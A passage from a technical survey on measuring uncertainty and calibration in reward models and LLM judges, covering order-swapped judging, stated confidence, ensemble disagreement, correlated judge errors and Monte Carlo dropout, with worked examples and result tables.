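This example also shows why the raw values can mislead. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a margin of 0.2 to a probability of 0.55, so it would give every discarded verdict a probability close to 0.5. But WildReward was not trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so its rewards need not fit that scale.

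*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) represents the reward for a response as a probability distribution over scores from 1 to 9, using the probabilities a language model gives those digits after reading the response. The probability that people prefer one response to another is the chance that a score drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. If the first response is equally likely to score 7 or 8, and the second 6 or 7, the first wins with probability 0.75 and ties with probability 0.25. A further training method uses labels of good, normal or bad to shift probability towards the digits 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively.

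On RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark covering chat, safety, maths and code, the paper measured the calibration of quality grades rather than preferences. It grouped the digits into the three quality levels and compared them with levels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The untuned Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 26.72%. Training on preferences reduced this to 10.62%, and adding the quality labels reduced it to 5.18%. Only the last model had trained on such levels, so it had an advantage on this test. It was slightly less accurate than the version without quality labels at choosing the better response in each pair (88.9% against 91.3%). The untuned model had no reward training, so the fall from 26.72% is not evidence that the method is better calibrated than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

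*CAMEL* offers evidence about ranking. Zhu and colleagues measured the verdict-token margin of Qwen3-14B on three preference datasets (code, maths and mixed), and accuracy rose steadily with the margin in all three. They then trained the model to give an immediate verdict and, if the margin was below 5, to write a short reflection and decide again. The table shows the trained model's accuracy.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
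|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reflection below a margin of 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Reflection on every pair | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Using the margin to decide when to reflect kept about 70% of the benefit of always reflecting. A margin of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.993, so if such probabilities were calibrated, reflection could correct at most about one in 150 of the verdicts just below the threshold. It is therefore better to treat the threshold as a cut-off in a ranking and choose it by testing. Zhu and colleagues also found that margins shrank after training, so a threshold or temperature fitted to the original model would need refitting.

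It might seem that a model's accuracy on a leaderboard is a good enough guide to its calibration. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested this on reward models from RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items and gives response i a probability of being best of

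exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)).

Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence follows correctness less closely in maths because a small slip can make a whole answer wrong. Their test used unscaled rewards, which puts models with rewards on a different scale at a disadvantage, though rescaling with a single temperature might remove it.

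### Asking a judge in both orders

The probability of a judge's verdict token depends partly on which response comes first. *SCOPE* deals with this through a score called Bidirectional Preference Entropy. The method runs the judge with response 1 as A and response 2 as B, then swaps them, recording the probability of verdict A in the first run and verdict B in the second. Both are probabilities that response 1 is better. Their average decides the verdict, and the entropy of that average is the uncertainty.

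Suppose the judge gives response 1 a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. Running only the first order would give an entropy of 0.20 nats, which looks confident. Averaging the two orders gives a probability of 0.65 and an entropy of 0.65 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69.

*SCOPE* compared this score with four others. The token probability and a stated confidence, from 0 (a total guess) to 1 (absolute certainty), both use a single order. Order-swap voting runs both orders but records only whether the two verdicts agree, so it can't distinguish a judge that gives 0.95 and 0.55 from one that gives 0.95 both times. The simulated annotators method runs the judge five times, with different example judgements in the prompt each time, and uses the share of runs that agree.

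The table gives results for two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench and Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench. *SCOPE* ran simulated annotators only on the smaller judges because of the cost.

| Signal | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.092 | 0.752 | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 0.059 | 0.485 | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Order-swap voting | 0.082 | 0.726 | 0.204 | 0.679 |
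| Simulated annotators | – | – | 0.182 | 0.600 |
| Bidirectional entropy | 0.062 | 0.761 | 0.174 | 0.777 |

Llama's stated confidence and its bidirectional score have almost the same ECE, 0.059 and 0.062, but their AUROCs are 0.485 and 0.761. A judge can have a low ECE and an AUROC near 0.5 if it outputs a confidence of about 0.9 on almost every pair and is right on 87% of them.

The pattern held across all four judges and three benchmarks in the main comparison. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the bidirectional score in seven of the twelve combinations, but its AUROC was never above 0.502. The bidirectional score's AUROC ranged from 0.685 to 0.822. It beat order-swap voting in every combination, even though the two methods give the same verdicts and therefore make the same errors.

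The gain over the ordinary token probability was smaller, averaging about 0.025 in AUROC. It ranged from 0.001 for Llama on Chatbot Arena, a set of comparisons by users, to 0.073 for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench. For a judge with little position bias, the second run may not be worth doubling the compute. The ECE of the bidirectional score was as high as 0.174, so it too needs rescaling before anyone uses its values. Its ranking is informative, so rescaling leaves a useful signal, which it would not do for Llama's stated confidence.

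*SCOPE* removed the usual request for an explanation from its prompt so that the judge wrote its verdict first. *CAMEL* also reads the margin before any reflection. If a judge reasons first, the probability of its verdict token depends on the reasoning it happened to write. A second run might produce a different argument and an equally confident opposite verdict. To capture that uncertainty, users have to run the judge several times and average the results.

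### Stated confidence in newer judges

Bidirectional entropy needs token probabilities, and the companies behind the leading models have been restricting access to them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Claude models have never provided token probabilities and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 provide them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens, down from twenty. Users of these judges may have to rely on stated confidence or repeated runs.

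Hsiao tested whether stated confidence has improved. The judges answered true or false to whether a single text was faithful to its source, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao then changed the prompt to warn the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and to ask for an argument on each side before the answer. The table shows ECE over nine sets of 300 examples.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Changed prompt |
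|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The changed prompt improved every judge's calibration. Almost all of the improvement came from the warning, while arguing both sides had little effect on ECE. The changes lowered the older judges' accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points on average but raised the newer judges' accuracy by 0.7 points.

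Newer judges were not reliably better calibrated. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a higher ECE than GPT-4o from 2024 with both prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was worse than Sonnet 4.5. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, similarly found that newer models were not always better, although larger models and more reasoning generally helped. GPT-6 Luna was also overconfident in the personalisation study described earlier.

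The ranking may have improved in newer models. Hsiao took summaries that experts had rated and compared the stated confidence of four GPT models with a score based on their token probabilities. Stated confidence agreed more closely with the experts in each successive model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while the agreement of the token-based score rose and fell. This suggests that the chance-level AUROCs of the 2024 judges may be out of date. But Hsiao studied judgements of one text at a time and measured agreement with quality ratings, so it is still untested whether these newer judges state lower confidence on the pairs they get wrong.

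The wording of the request may also matter. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge directly for the probability that response A was better than response B, and compared the answers with token probabilities on 490 pairs. The average gap between predicted and observed win rates was 0.12 for the direct question and 0.27 for the token probabilities. Where the token probability for A averaged 0.03, A won 31% of the time. Temperature scaling would not have fixed the token probabilities, because A's win rate hardly rose with them. A won 57% of pairs where they averaged 0.31, but only 36% where they averaged 0.69.

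This conflicts with the *SCOPE* results, where token probability gave the better ranking. One possible reason is that *SCOPE* asked how certain the judge was of its verdict, which invites a high number every time, whereas asking it to compare A with B makes it commit to a position between the two. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. The two therefore need to be tested separately.

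### What a single probability cannot separate

Even a perfectly calibrated probability can't show whether people disagree about a pair or the model doesn't know which answer is better. As with the poems and the Swahili answers, both kinds of pair can get the same probability, and rescaling then gives both the same new one. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* acknowledges this limit in its own method, which does not model epistemic uncertainty.

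Averaging over both response orders can also hide the reason for uncertainty. An average of 0.5 may come from a real toss-up or from position bias, and users can tell which by keeping both probabilities. A large gap between the two probabilities is a fault in the judge and does not mean that people disagree about the responses.

Confident mistakes are a harder problem. In a comparison by Peng and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a 2024 reward model, is right on 88.9% of RM-Bench's easy pairs but only 42.1% of its hard pairs, which test whether length and style mislead the model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a verdict's confidence can't go below 0.5, so the model's average confidence on the hard pairs exceeds its accuracy at any temperature. If a reward model has learned to favour long answers, a long wrong answer can get as wide a margin as a good one, and nothing computed from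 that margin will tell them apart. To catch such an error, users need another source of information, such as a second model that doesn't share the same bias.

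## Do ensembles disagree where they are wrong?

In experiments from 2022 to 2026, disagreement among ensemble members rose with error, but only moderately. When members give a pair different probabilities, at least one of them must be off, so disagreement can signal error. It can't reveal a mistake that all the members make in the same way, and models with a common origin shared many of their mistakes in these experiments.

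### Building an ensemble

If developers trained every ensemble member from the same starting weights on the same comparisons in the same order, they would get identical models. They have to make the members differ, and larger differences usually take more compute.

| Construction | What differs between members | Cost of five members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | The final layer | Little more than one model |
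| LoRA adapters | Small added weights and the final layer | One stored model plus adapters, but about five runs per response |
| Full fine-tuning | Random seed or training data and, by the end, every weight | Five fine-tuned models to train, store and run |
| Separate pretraining | All of this, plus the pretrained model | Five pretraining runs on top |

An ensemble with separate heads attaches several final layers to one shared network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used this design on Gemma-2B, a small 2024 model. The heads had 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and one run of the network produced every head's reward. All the heads take the same internal state as input, so if the network represents a good and a bad response identically, each head gives both the same reward.

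LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to them. Each ensemble member has its own B and A. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-member ensemble whose trainable weights came to 1.25% of the parameters of Llama2-7B.

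Full fine-tuning lets every parameter change, and members can also learn from different data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used a form of bootstrap sampling. For each member, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member learned from about half the data. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) gave each of five members about 10,000 comparisons on prompts that no other member saw. Such splits leave each member less data to learn from.

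Separate pretraining is rare because it is expensive. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with five seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Combining models that different companies have already pretrained is cheaper, and most panels of LLM judges work this way.

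### What the spread measures

Suppose three ensemble members estimate the probability that a response is preferred as 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The ensemble's prediction is the mean, 0.73. Its uncertainty is the spread of the three estimates, which can be measured by their variance (0.016 here) or by the mutual information described earlier.

Spread has an exact relation to error, which Krogh and Vedelsby found in 1994 and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) restates for yes-or-no questions. If z is 1 when people choose the response and 0 when they don't, then

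(mean − z)² = average of (pᵢ − z)² − average of (pᵢ − mean)².

If people choose the response in the example, the members' squared errors average 0.087. Subtracting the variance of 0.016 leaves 0.071, the squared error of the mean.

So the spread equals the error that averaging has already removed. Users care about the remaining error of 0.071, which the spread does not directly measure. Disagreement is a useful warning only if the removed and remaining errors tend to be large on the same pairs, and that has to be tested.

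### Scores can differ when preferences agree

The measured disagreement between reward models depends on whether we compare their rewards for a single response or their margins, the differences in reward between two responses. Suppose three models give a pair of responses rewards of (2, 1), (5, 4) and (9, 8). The rewards for the first response have a standard deviation of 3.5, but the margin is always 1, so all three models predict the same 73% preference for the first response.

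Xu and colleagues object to measuring the uncertainty of a single score. They argue that, even with infinite data, training could return any of the equivalent reward models, whose scores differ by an offset. High variance across an ensemble may therefore reflect uncertainty about how good a response is, or only different offsets among the members.

The offsets also spoil other ways of combining scores, such as cautiously taking the lowest reward that any member gives. In the example, the first model has the lowest offset, so it always gives the lowest reward and the other two have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore penalized the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, as described earlier. In the example, this penalty would turn all three pairs of rewards into (0.5, −0.5). But it applies only to training pairs, so the members' offsets may still differ on new prompts.

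Subtracting each member's average reward over several responses to the same prompt removes the offset on new prompts too. Standardising each member's scores over a whole dataset does not remove it, because the offset can vary between prompts (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*). Training on ratings is another solution. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that a loss that compares rewards with ratings penalises a shift in the scores, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss.

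The simplest way to measure disagreement is still the spread of the members' margins or of their probabilities, but these two measures can rank pairs differently. Margins of 1 and 3 are as far apart as margins of 5 and 7, but the first two give probabilities of 73% and 95%, while the others give 99.3% and 99.9%. The second disagreement is therefore negligible when measured in probabilities, which is reasonable when the question is whether a verdict is wrong.

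### A test against known probabilities

Gleave and Irving ran the most direct early test of whether ensemble members disagree more where the ensemble is wrong. They used 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and small versions of DeepMind's Gopher language model with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each ensemble member a new, randomly initialized final layer, then trained the whole network.

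The ensembles' average probabilities were well calibrated against human choices, even though the models agreed with people on only 61–65% of the test comparisons. Calibration improved with larger models and more training data. But the calibration of the average measures total uncertainty. To test the epistemic part, Gleave and Irving needed the true preference probability for each pair, which they couldn't get from a single human label.

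They got around this by training a reward model, which they called the oracle, on all the human comparisons and treating its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels at random according to those probabilities, then trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs with these labels. For each test pair, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. This is zero exactly when the two match, even if both give 0.5, so real toss-ups don't count against the ensemble. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the members' probabilities.

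The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value reported. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Larger models did modestly better, and bootstrap sampling made no significant difference. Using disagreement to choose which pairs to label was no better than choosing them at random.

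A correlation of 0.36 is better than it looks, because even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach 1. An ensemble can be highly uncertain about a pair and still land close to the truth by luck. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation varies between pairs, but is within a factor of 1.65 of its median for two-thirds of them. Knowing every standard deviation exactly would then give a rank correlation of only about 0.4. If uncertainty varied more, the limit would be higher and 0.36 would be a poorer result.

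Adding members to an ensemble can only reduce the sampling noise in its estimate of the spread; it can't reveal a mistake that every member makes. The estimate is very noisy with three members, but with 42 the typical sampling error is already down to about a fifth of the variance. Gleave and Irving's suggestion that ensembles of thousands might be good enough therefore seems optimistic.

### What shared errors do to disagreement

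Gleave and Irving suspected that their members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. The algebra of correlated errors, which Afrin and Shihab apply to reward models and judges, makes the idea precise. Split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part uⱼ of its own:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ.

Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between any two members is 0.8. Then c has a variance of 0.8 and each uⱼ has a variance of 0.2. Averaging five members divides the individual part by five but leaves the shared part alone, so the variance of the average error is

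0.8 + 0.2 / 5 = 0.84.

The shared part moves every score equally, so it creates no disagreement. The expected variance between members is therefore only 0.2 (or 0.16 if one divides by five instead of four when computing it). In general, with J members and correlation ρ, the remaining error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/J and the disagreement is 1 − ρ. For five members:

| Correlation between errors | Error left after averaging | Expected disagreement |
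|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

As members become more alike, the ensemble gets worse and looks more certain.

Shared errors explain why disagreement is too small, but not necessarily why it ranks pairs badly. If the shared errors were largest on the same pairs as the individual ones, disagreement would still rank the pairs correctly, and multiplying it by a constant would correct its size. The ranking gets worse when members are wrong together on pairs where their individual errors are small. For example, the members of a reward model ensemble might all favour long answers. Gleave and Irving's explanation was a conjecture, because they had no separately pretrained members to compare with.

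No one can measure the members' shared error from their scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. Only outside labels can distinguish the two cases. Noisy labels exaggerate the shared error, because one wrong label makes every member that was right look wrong at once.

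### Making members more diverse

Eisenstein and colleagues made part of the missing comparison, using 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy on familiar data. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners among 16 responses more than half the time, on both summaries and chat. When one model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run rated its pick higher than models from other runs did. Varying the pretraining seed therefore makes ensemble members differ more, and ensembles built this way were more robust when developers optimised against them. But some errors remained. In one case, every member gave a high reward to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Varying the seed left the pretraining corpus and preference data the same for every model.

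Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how quickly disagreement disappears as members share more of their training. They trained small character-level language models and let copies of a partly trained model continue separately. Compared with fully independent runs,

share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445.

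Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement, and copies that separate for only the last tenth lose about 82%. LoRA adapters on a late checkpoint disagreed two to four times less still. These models predicted text, and training on preferences may make ensemble members differ in other ways. But most reward model ensembles share all their pretraining, so the result gives some support to Gleave and Irving's conjecture.

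Zhai and colleagues tried to restore diversity to a LoRA ensemble without extra pretraining. They stacked the members' A matrices and trained the ensemble to increase the ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its overall size. This ratio is larger when the members' updates point in different directions. The table gives results for five-member ensembles of OPT-350M on Reddit summaries and Llama2-7B on chat.

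| Training method | OPT accuracy | OPT ECE | Llama2 accuracy | Llama2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 69.4% | 0.485 | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Diverse LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.481 | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term helped Llama2 slightly and made no difference to OPT. The ECEs are poor evidence about calibration. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and always states 50% confidence would have an ECE of 0.20 by the usual method, so the values near 0.5 probably result from how ECE was calculated. Zhai and colleagues scaled the margins so that the largest in the test set corresponded to 99% confidence, then grouped pairs by the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's. If they kept the sign of that difference, every positive value is a correct prediction and every negative value is an error, so nearly every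 group has an accuracy of 0 or 1.

They also tracked the ensemble's uncertainty as RLHF moved a language model away from its starting point, measuring the distance by KL divergence. The ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty rose sharply between 0 and 50, then hardly separated good responses from those of over-optimised models, at distances of roughly 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually, which makes it a better gauge of drift.

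It is less clearly a better gauge of error. Zhai and colleagues measured the standard deviation of raw scores for single responses, which differing offsets between members can inflate. Their preference loss also depends only on the members' average reward, so it doesn't change if one member's reward rises and another's falls by the same amount. Members can therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge.

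Forcing ensemble members to disagree can also make them worse. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that the theoretical benefit of diversity assumes the members' quality stays fixed. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a diversity penalty, their models disagreed more, but each one predicted text less well, which largely cancelled the gain.

### Recent tests on preference pairs

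Formenti and colleagues tested an ensemble of five models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small 2024 model, on 37,614 new pairs of chatbot responses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled both the training and the test pairs. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of the test pairs. Its accuracy was 92.0% on the tenth of pairs where its members disagreed least and 59.4% on the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helped predict errors, but less well than the ensemble's average probability did.

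| Uncertainty score | AUROC | Error rate in the most uncertain tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the average to 50:50 | 0.707 | 47.5% |
| Variance of members' probabilities | 0.670 | 40.6% |
| Mutual information | 0.654 | 39.7% |

Even with separate training data, the members made similar predictions. The variance of their predictions averaged 0.0067, so by Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the ensemble's squared error was only 0.0067 lower than its members' average. For comparison, always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. The ensemble's accuracy was 75.7%, barely above its members' 74.1–75.2%.

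The comparison favours the average probability because it uses a single yes-or-no label, which makes many near-ties count as errors. Ensemble members can agree that a pair is close to 50:50 and still be "wrong" about it half the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead measured error as the distance from a stronger model's full distribution, which leaves out that randomness. By that measure, disagreement among their larger models ranked errors better than a single model's entropy did. The average is therefore the better guide to whether a verdict will match the next label. There is a stronger case for using disagreement to find gaps in what the model has learned.

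Formenti and colleagues also found a case where disagreement and error moved in opposite directions. They trained two language models to write pairs of responses, one to raise the ensemble's disagreement and the other to lower it. Average variance rose from 0.0051 on the untrained models' pairs to 0.0139 on the new ones, but the ensemble reversed DeepSeek's preference less often, on 19.4% of pairs instead of 34.3%. Within the new pairs, reversals were still more common when disagreement was high, making up 29.7% of the pairs above a fixed threshold. A threshold set on one source of responses may therefore correspond to a different error rate on another.

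### Panels of different models

LLM judges from different companies should be more diverse than fine-tuned copies of one model. Researchers often summarise their independence as an effective number of judges,

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much. Five members with a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together they were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges on preference pairs from RewardBench and 2.2 on a language-inference task with 100 human labels per item. On the inference task, the panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous verdicts and about 63% of the rest. Disagreement therefore helped identify errors, but unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than those of nine independent judges,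 which would almost always be right. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined where the dependence comes from. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models, as the shared-pretraining explanation predicts. But separate pretraining is evidently not enough to make errors independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench. They were 92% accurate on average, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

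The effect of model family on error correlation also varies with the task. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to label products, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found a similar gap on UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot comparisons. On RewardBench, though, judges from the same family were slightly less correlated than judges from different ones.

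Mixing strong and weak judges gave the most independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges on RewardBench. The panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Weak judges can lower the correlation by making mistakes that strong judges don't, and the resulting disagreement is often a false alarm. A fair test of diversity would use judges of similar accuracy and measure whether their disagreement separates right verdicts from wrong ones better when they are built on different pretrained models than when they share one.

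## What do dropout and Bayesian approximations add to a single model?

An ensemble requires several trained models, but developers can get a spread of predictions from one. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the model and compares the results. The Laplace approximation estimates how far the trained weights could move and still fit the training data. Other models learn to output a variance along with each reward. There is little direct evidence that any of these methods detects wrong preference verdicts better than the model's ordinary probability does.

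### Several passes over one pair

Dropout began as a training technique that sets the outputs of a random share of a network's units to zero at each step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same pair through the model several times, and treats each result as the prediction of a slightly different model.

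Suppose a reward model's final layer adds up four features, and the differences between two responses contribute 1.0, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.2 to the margin. The total is 1.4, an 80% preference. At a dropout rate of 0.5, each pass drops each contribution with probability one half and doubles the ones it keeps, so the margin still averages 1.4 over many passes. Five passes might look like this:

| Contributions kept | Margin | Probability |
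|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.97 |
| 1.0, −0.6, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.8, −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| −0.6, 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 1.0, 0.8, −0.6 | 2.4 | 0.92 |

The average probability is 0.71, and its entropy is 0.60 nats. The entropies of the five passes average 0.45 nats. The difference, 0.15 nats, is the mutual information, which counts as epistemic uncertainty, as it does for an ensemble. In *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do this calculation with ten passes of a pairwise preference model.

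A reward model scores the two responses separately, so each dropout pass should drop the same units for both. Otherwise, features that the responses share, which should cancel out, add to the variation between passes. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which learned rewards for Atari games, kept the dropped units the same within each training pair because each set of dropped units represents one member of a large ensemble.

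### What sets the size of the spread

In the example, dropout at rate d multiplies each contribution cᵢ by 0 with probability d and by 1/(1 − d) otherwise. The standard deviation of the margin is therefore

√( d/(1 − d) × sum of cᵢ² ).

This gives a spread of 1.43 at a dropout rate of 0.5, 0.48 at 0.1 and 0.20 at 0.02. Developers can make the spread almost as large or small as they like by changing the rate, so they can't interpret its size until they compare it with actual errors. In this linear case, changing the rate doesn't affect how pairs rank by spread, because it multiplies every spread by the same factor.

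The number of training pairs doesn't appear in the formula. If ten times as many comparisons led to the same weights, the spread would stay the same, even though the predictions would rest on much more evidence. The spread depends instead on how few features make up the margin. A margin of 1.4 built from 100 equal contributions has a standard deviation of only 0.14 at a dropout rate of 0.5. More data can still change the spread by changing the weights, or by changing the dropout rate if developers learn it for each layer instead of setting it by hand. *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024) mentions this option in work on comparing images.

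It also matters which layers use dropout. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) applies it only to the last layer. This can take very little extra compute, because the rest of the network needs to run only once, but every pass then starts from the same internal state, a weakness shared by ensembles with separate heads. Dropout in earlier layers lets the internal state vary, but most of the network must run again for each pass.

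Gal and Ghahramani (2016) showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference over the weights, which is the theoretical case for using dropout to estimate uncertainty. But developers usually train reward models without dropout (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discretizing Reward Models*). Turning it on only after training measures how sensitive the model is to randomly dropping units, which may or may not reflect its uncertainty about which response is preferred.

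### Does dropout find wrong verdicts?

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test on preference data. They had a reward model label pairs of responses, then used a separate pairwise classifier with dropout to decide which labels to trust. On three sets of 200 pairs with known answers, they compared the share of wrong labels among pairs selected by low dropout uncertainty, by widest reward margin, by highest reward and at random. Selecting by dropout uncertainty gave the fewest wrong labels, and they reported reductions of more than 20%, 10% and 3%, apparently relative to random choice, highest reward and widest margin respectively. An error rate of 20% measured on 200 pairs has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the advantage over selecting by margin may be due to chance.

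The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the dropout spread. The classifier is a second model, so its ordinary probability, which the test didn't include, might have caught the reward model's mistakes just as well. Mutual information is a risky guide to which labels are sound, because it is close to zero whenever the dropout passes agree, even if they all give 0.5 or all reject the label.

On other tasks, dropout can assign lower uncertainty to wrong predictions than to right ones. *SECURE-AI* (2026) used 20 dropout passes of a model that detects coughs in sound recordings. The entropy of the averaged prediction was 0.451 on wrong predictions and 0.571 on right ones, and keeping only the most confident half of the predictions lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points. The model made the same mistakes in every pass, so disagreement between passes could not reveal them. A reward model that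 has learned to favour long answers could fail in the same way if many of its units carry information about length.

### Using the spread to find ties

Viswanathan and colleagues use dropout to identify responses whose rewards should be treated as equal. Reward models rarely give two responses the same score, even when neither is better. For a prompt that asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, Skywork V1, a 2024 reward model, gives Novak Djokovic a reward of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, though both answers are correct. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, gets −18.8. Reinforcement learning uses these differences to train a language model, so the model can learn preferences that have nothing to do with quality.

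They measure the problem with two probabilities. For responses a and b to the same prompt and a tolerance ε,

discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good ).

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability at zero tolerance and still give different rewards to every pair of equally good responses. Suppose the reward rises by one unit per level of quality, plus uniform noise of up to half a unit either way. The reward always orders better and worse responses correctly, but the average of its two scores never exceeds 5/6 at any tolerance. A well-placed threshold between two levels of quality would score 1 on both.

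In practice no one knows where to put the thresholds, so the method groups responses by their rewards. It runs each response four times at a dropout rate of 0.02 and takes the standard deviation of the rewards. It then treats each reward as an independent Gaussian and calculates the probability that two of them are within Δ of each other. Responses share a group only if this probability exceeds a cut-off for every pair in the group. Finally, the method ranks the groups by average reward and assigns them whole-number rewards.

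For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 and the cut-off is 0.8. Two rewards that are 6 apart, each with a standard deviation of 2, have a 92% probability of being within 10 of each other, so the responses can share a group. If the standard deviations are 5, the probability falls to 70% and the responses are not grouped. When the rewards are more than Δ apart, the probability is below 0.5, however large the spread. All the cut-offs in the experiments are 0.6 or higher, so a large dropout spread can prevent a tie but not create one. Most of the method's effect may therefore come from Δ, and no baseline grouped responses by the reward gap alone. Results barely changed between 3 and 12 passes, which fits this reading.

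The main test uses the ties subset of RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark in which some prompts have several correct answers. All correct answers count as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad, and the tolerance is 10% of the spread of rewards for each prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Grouped | Specificity, raw | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
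| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

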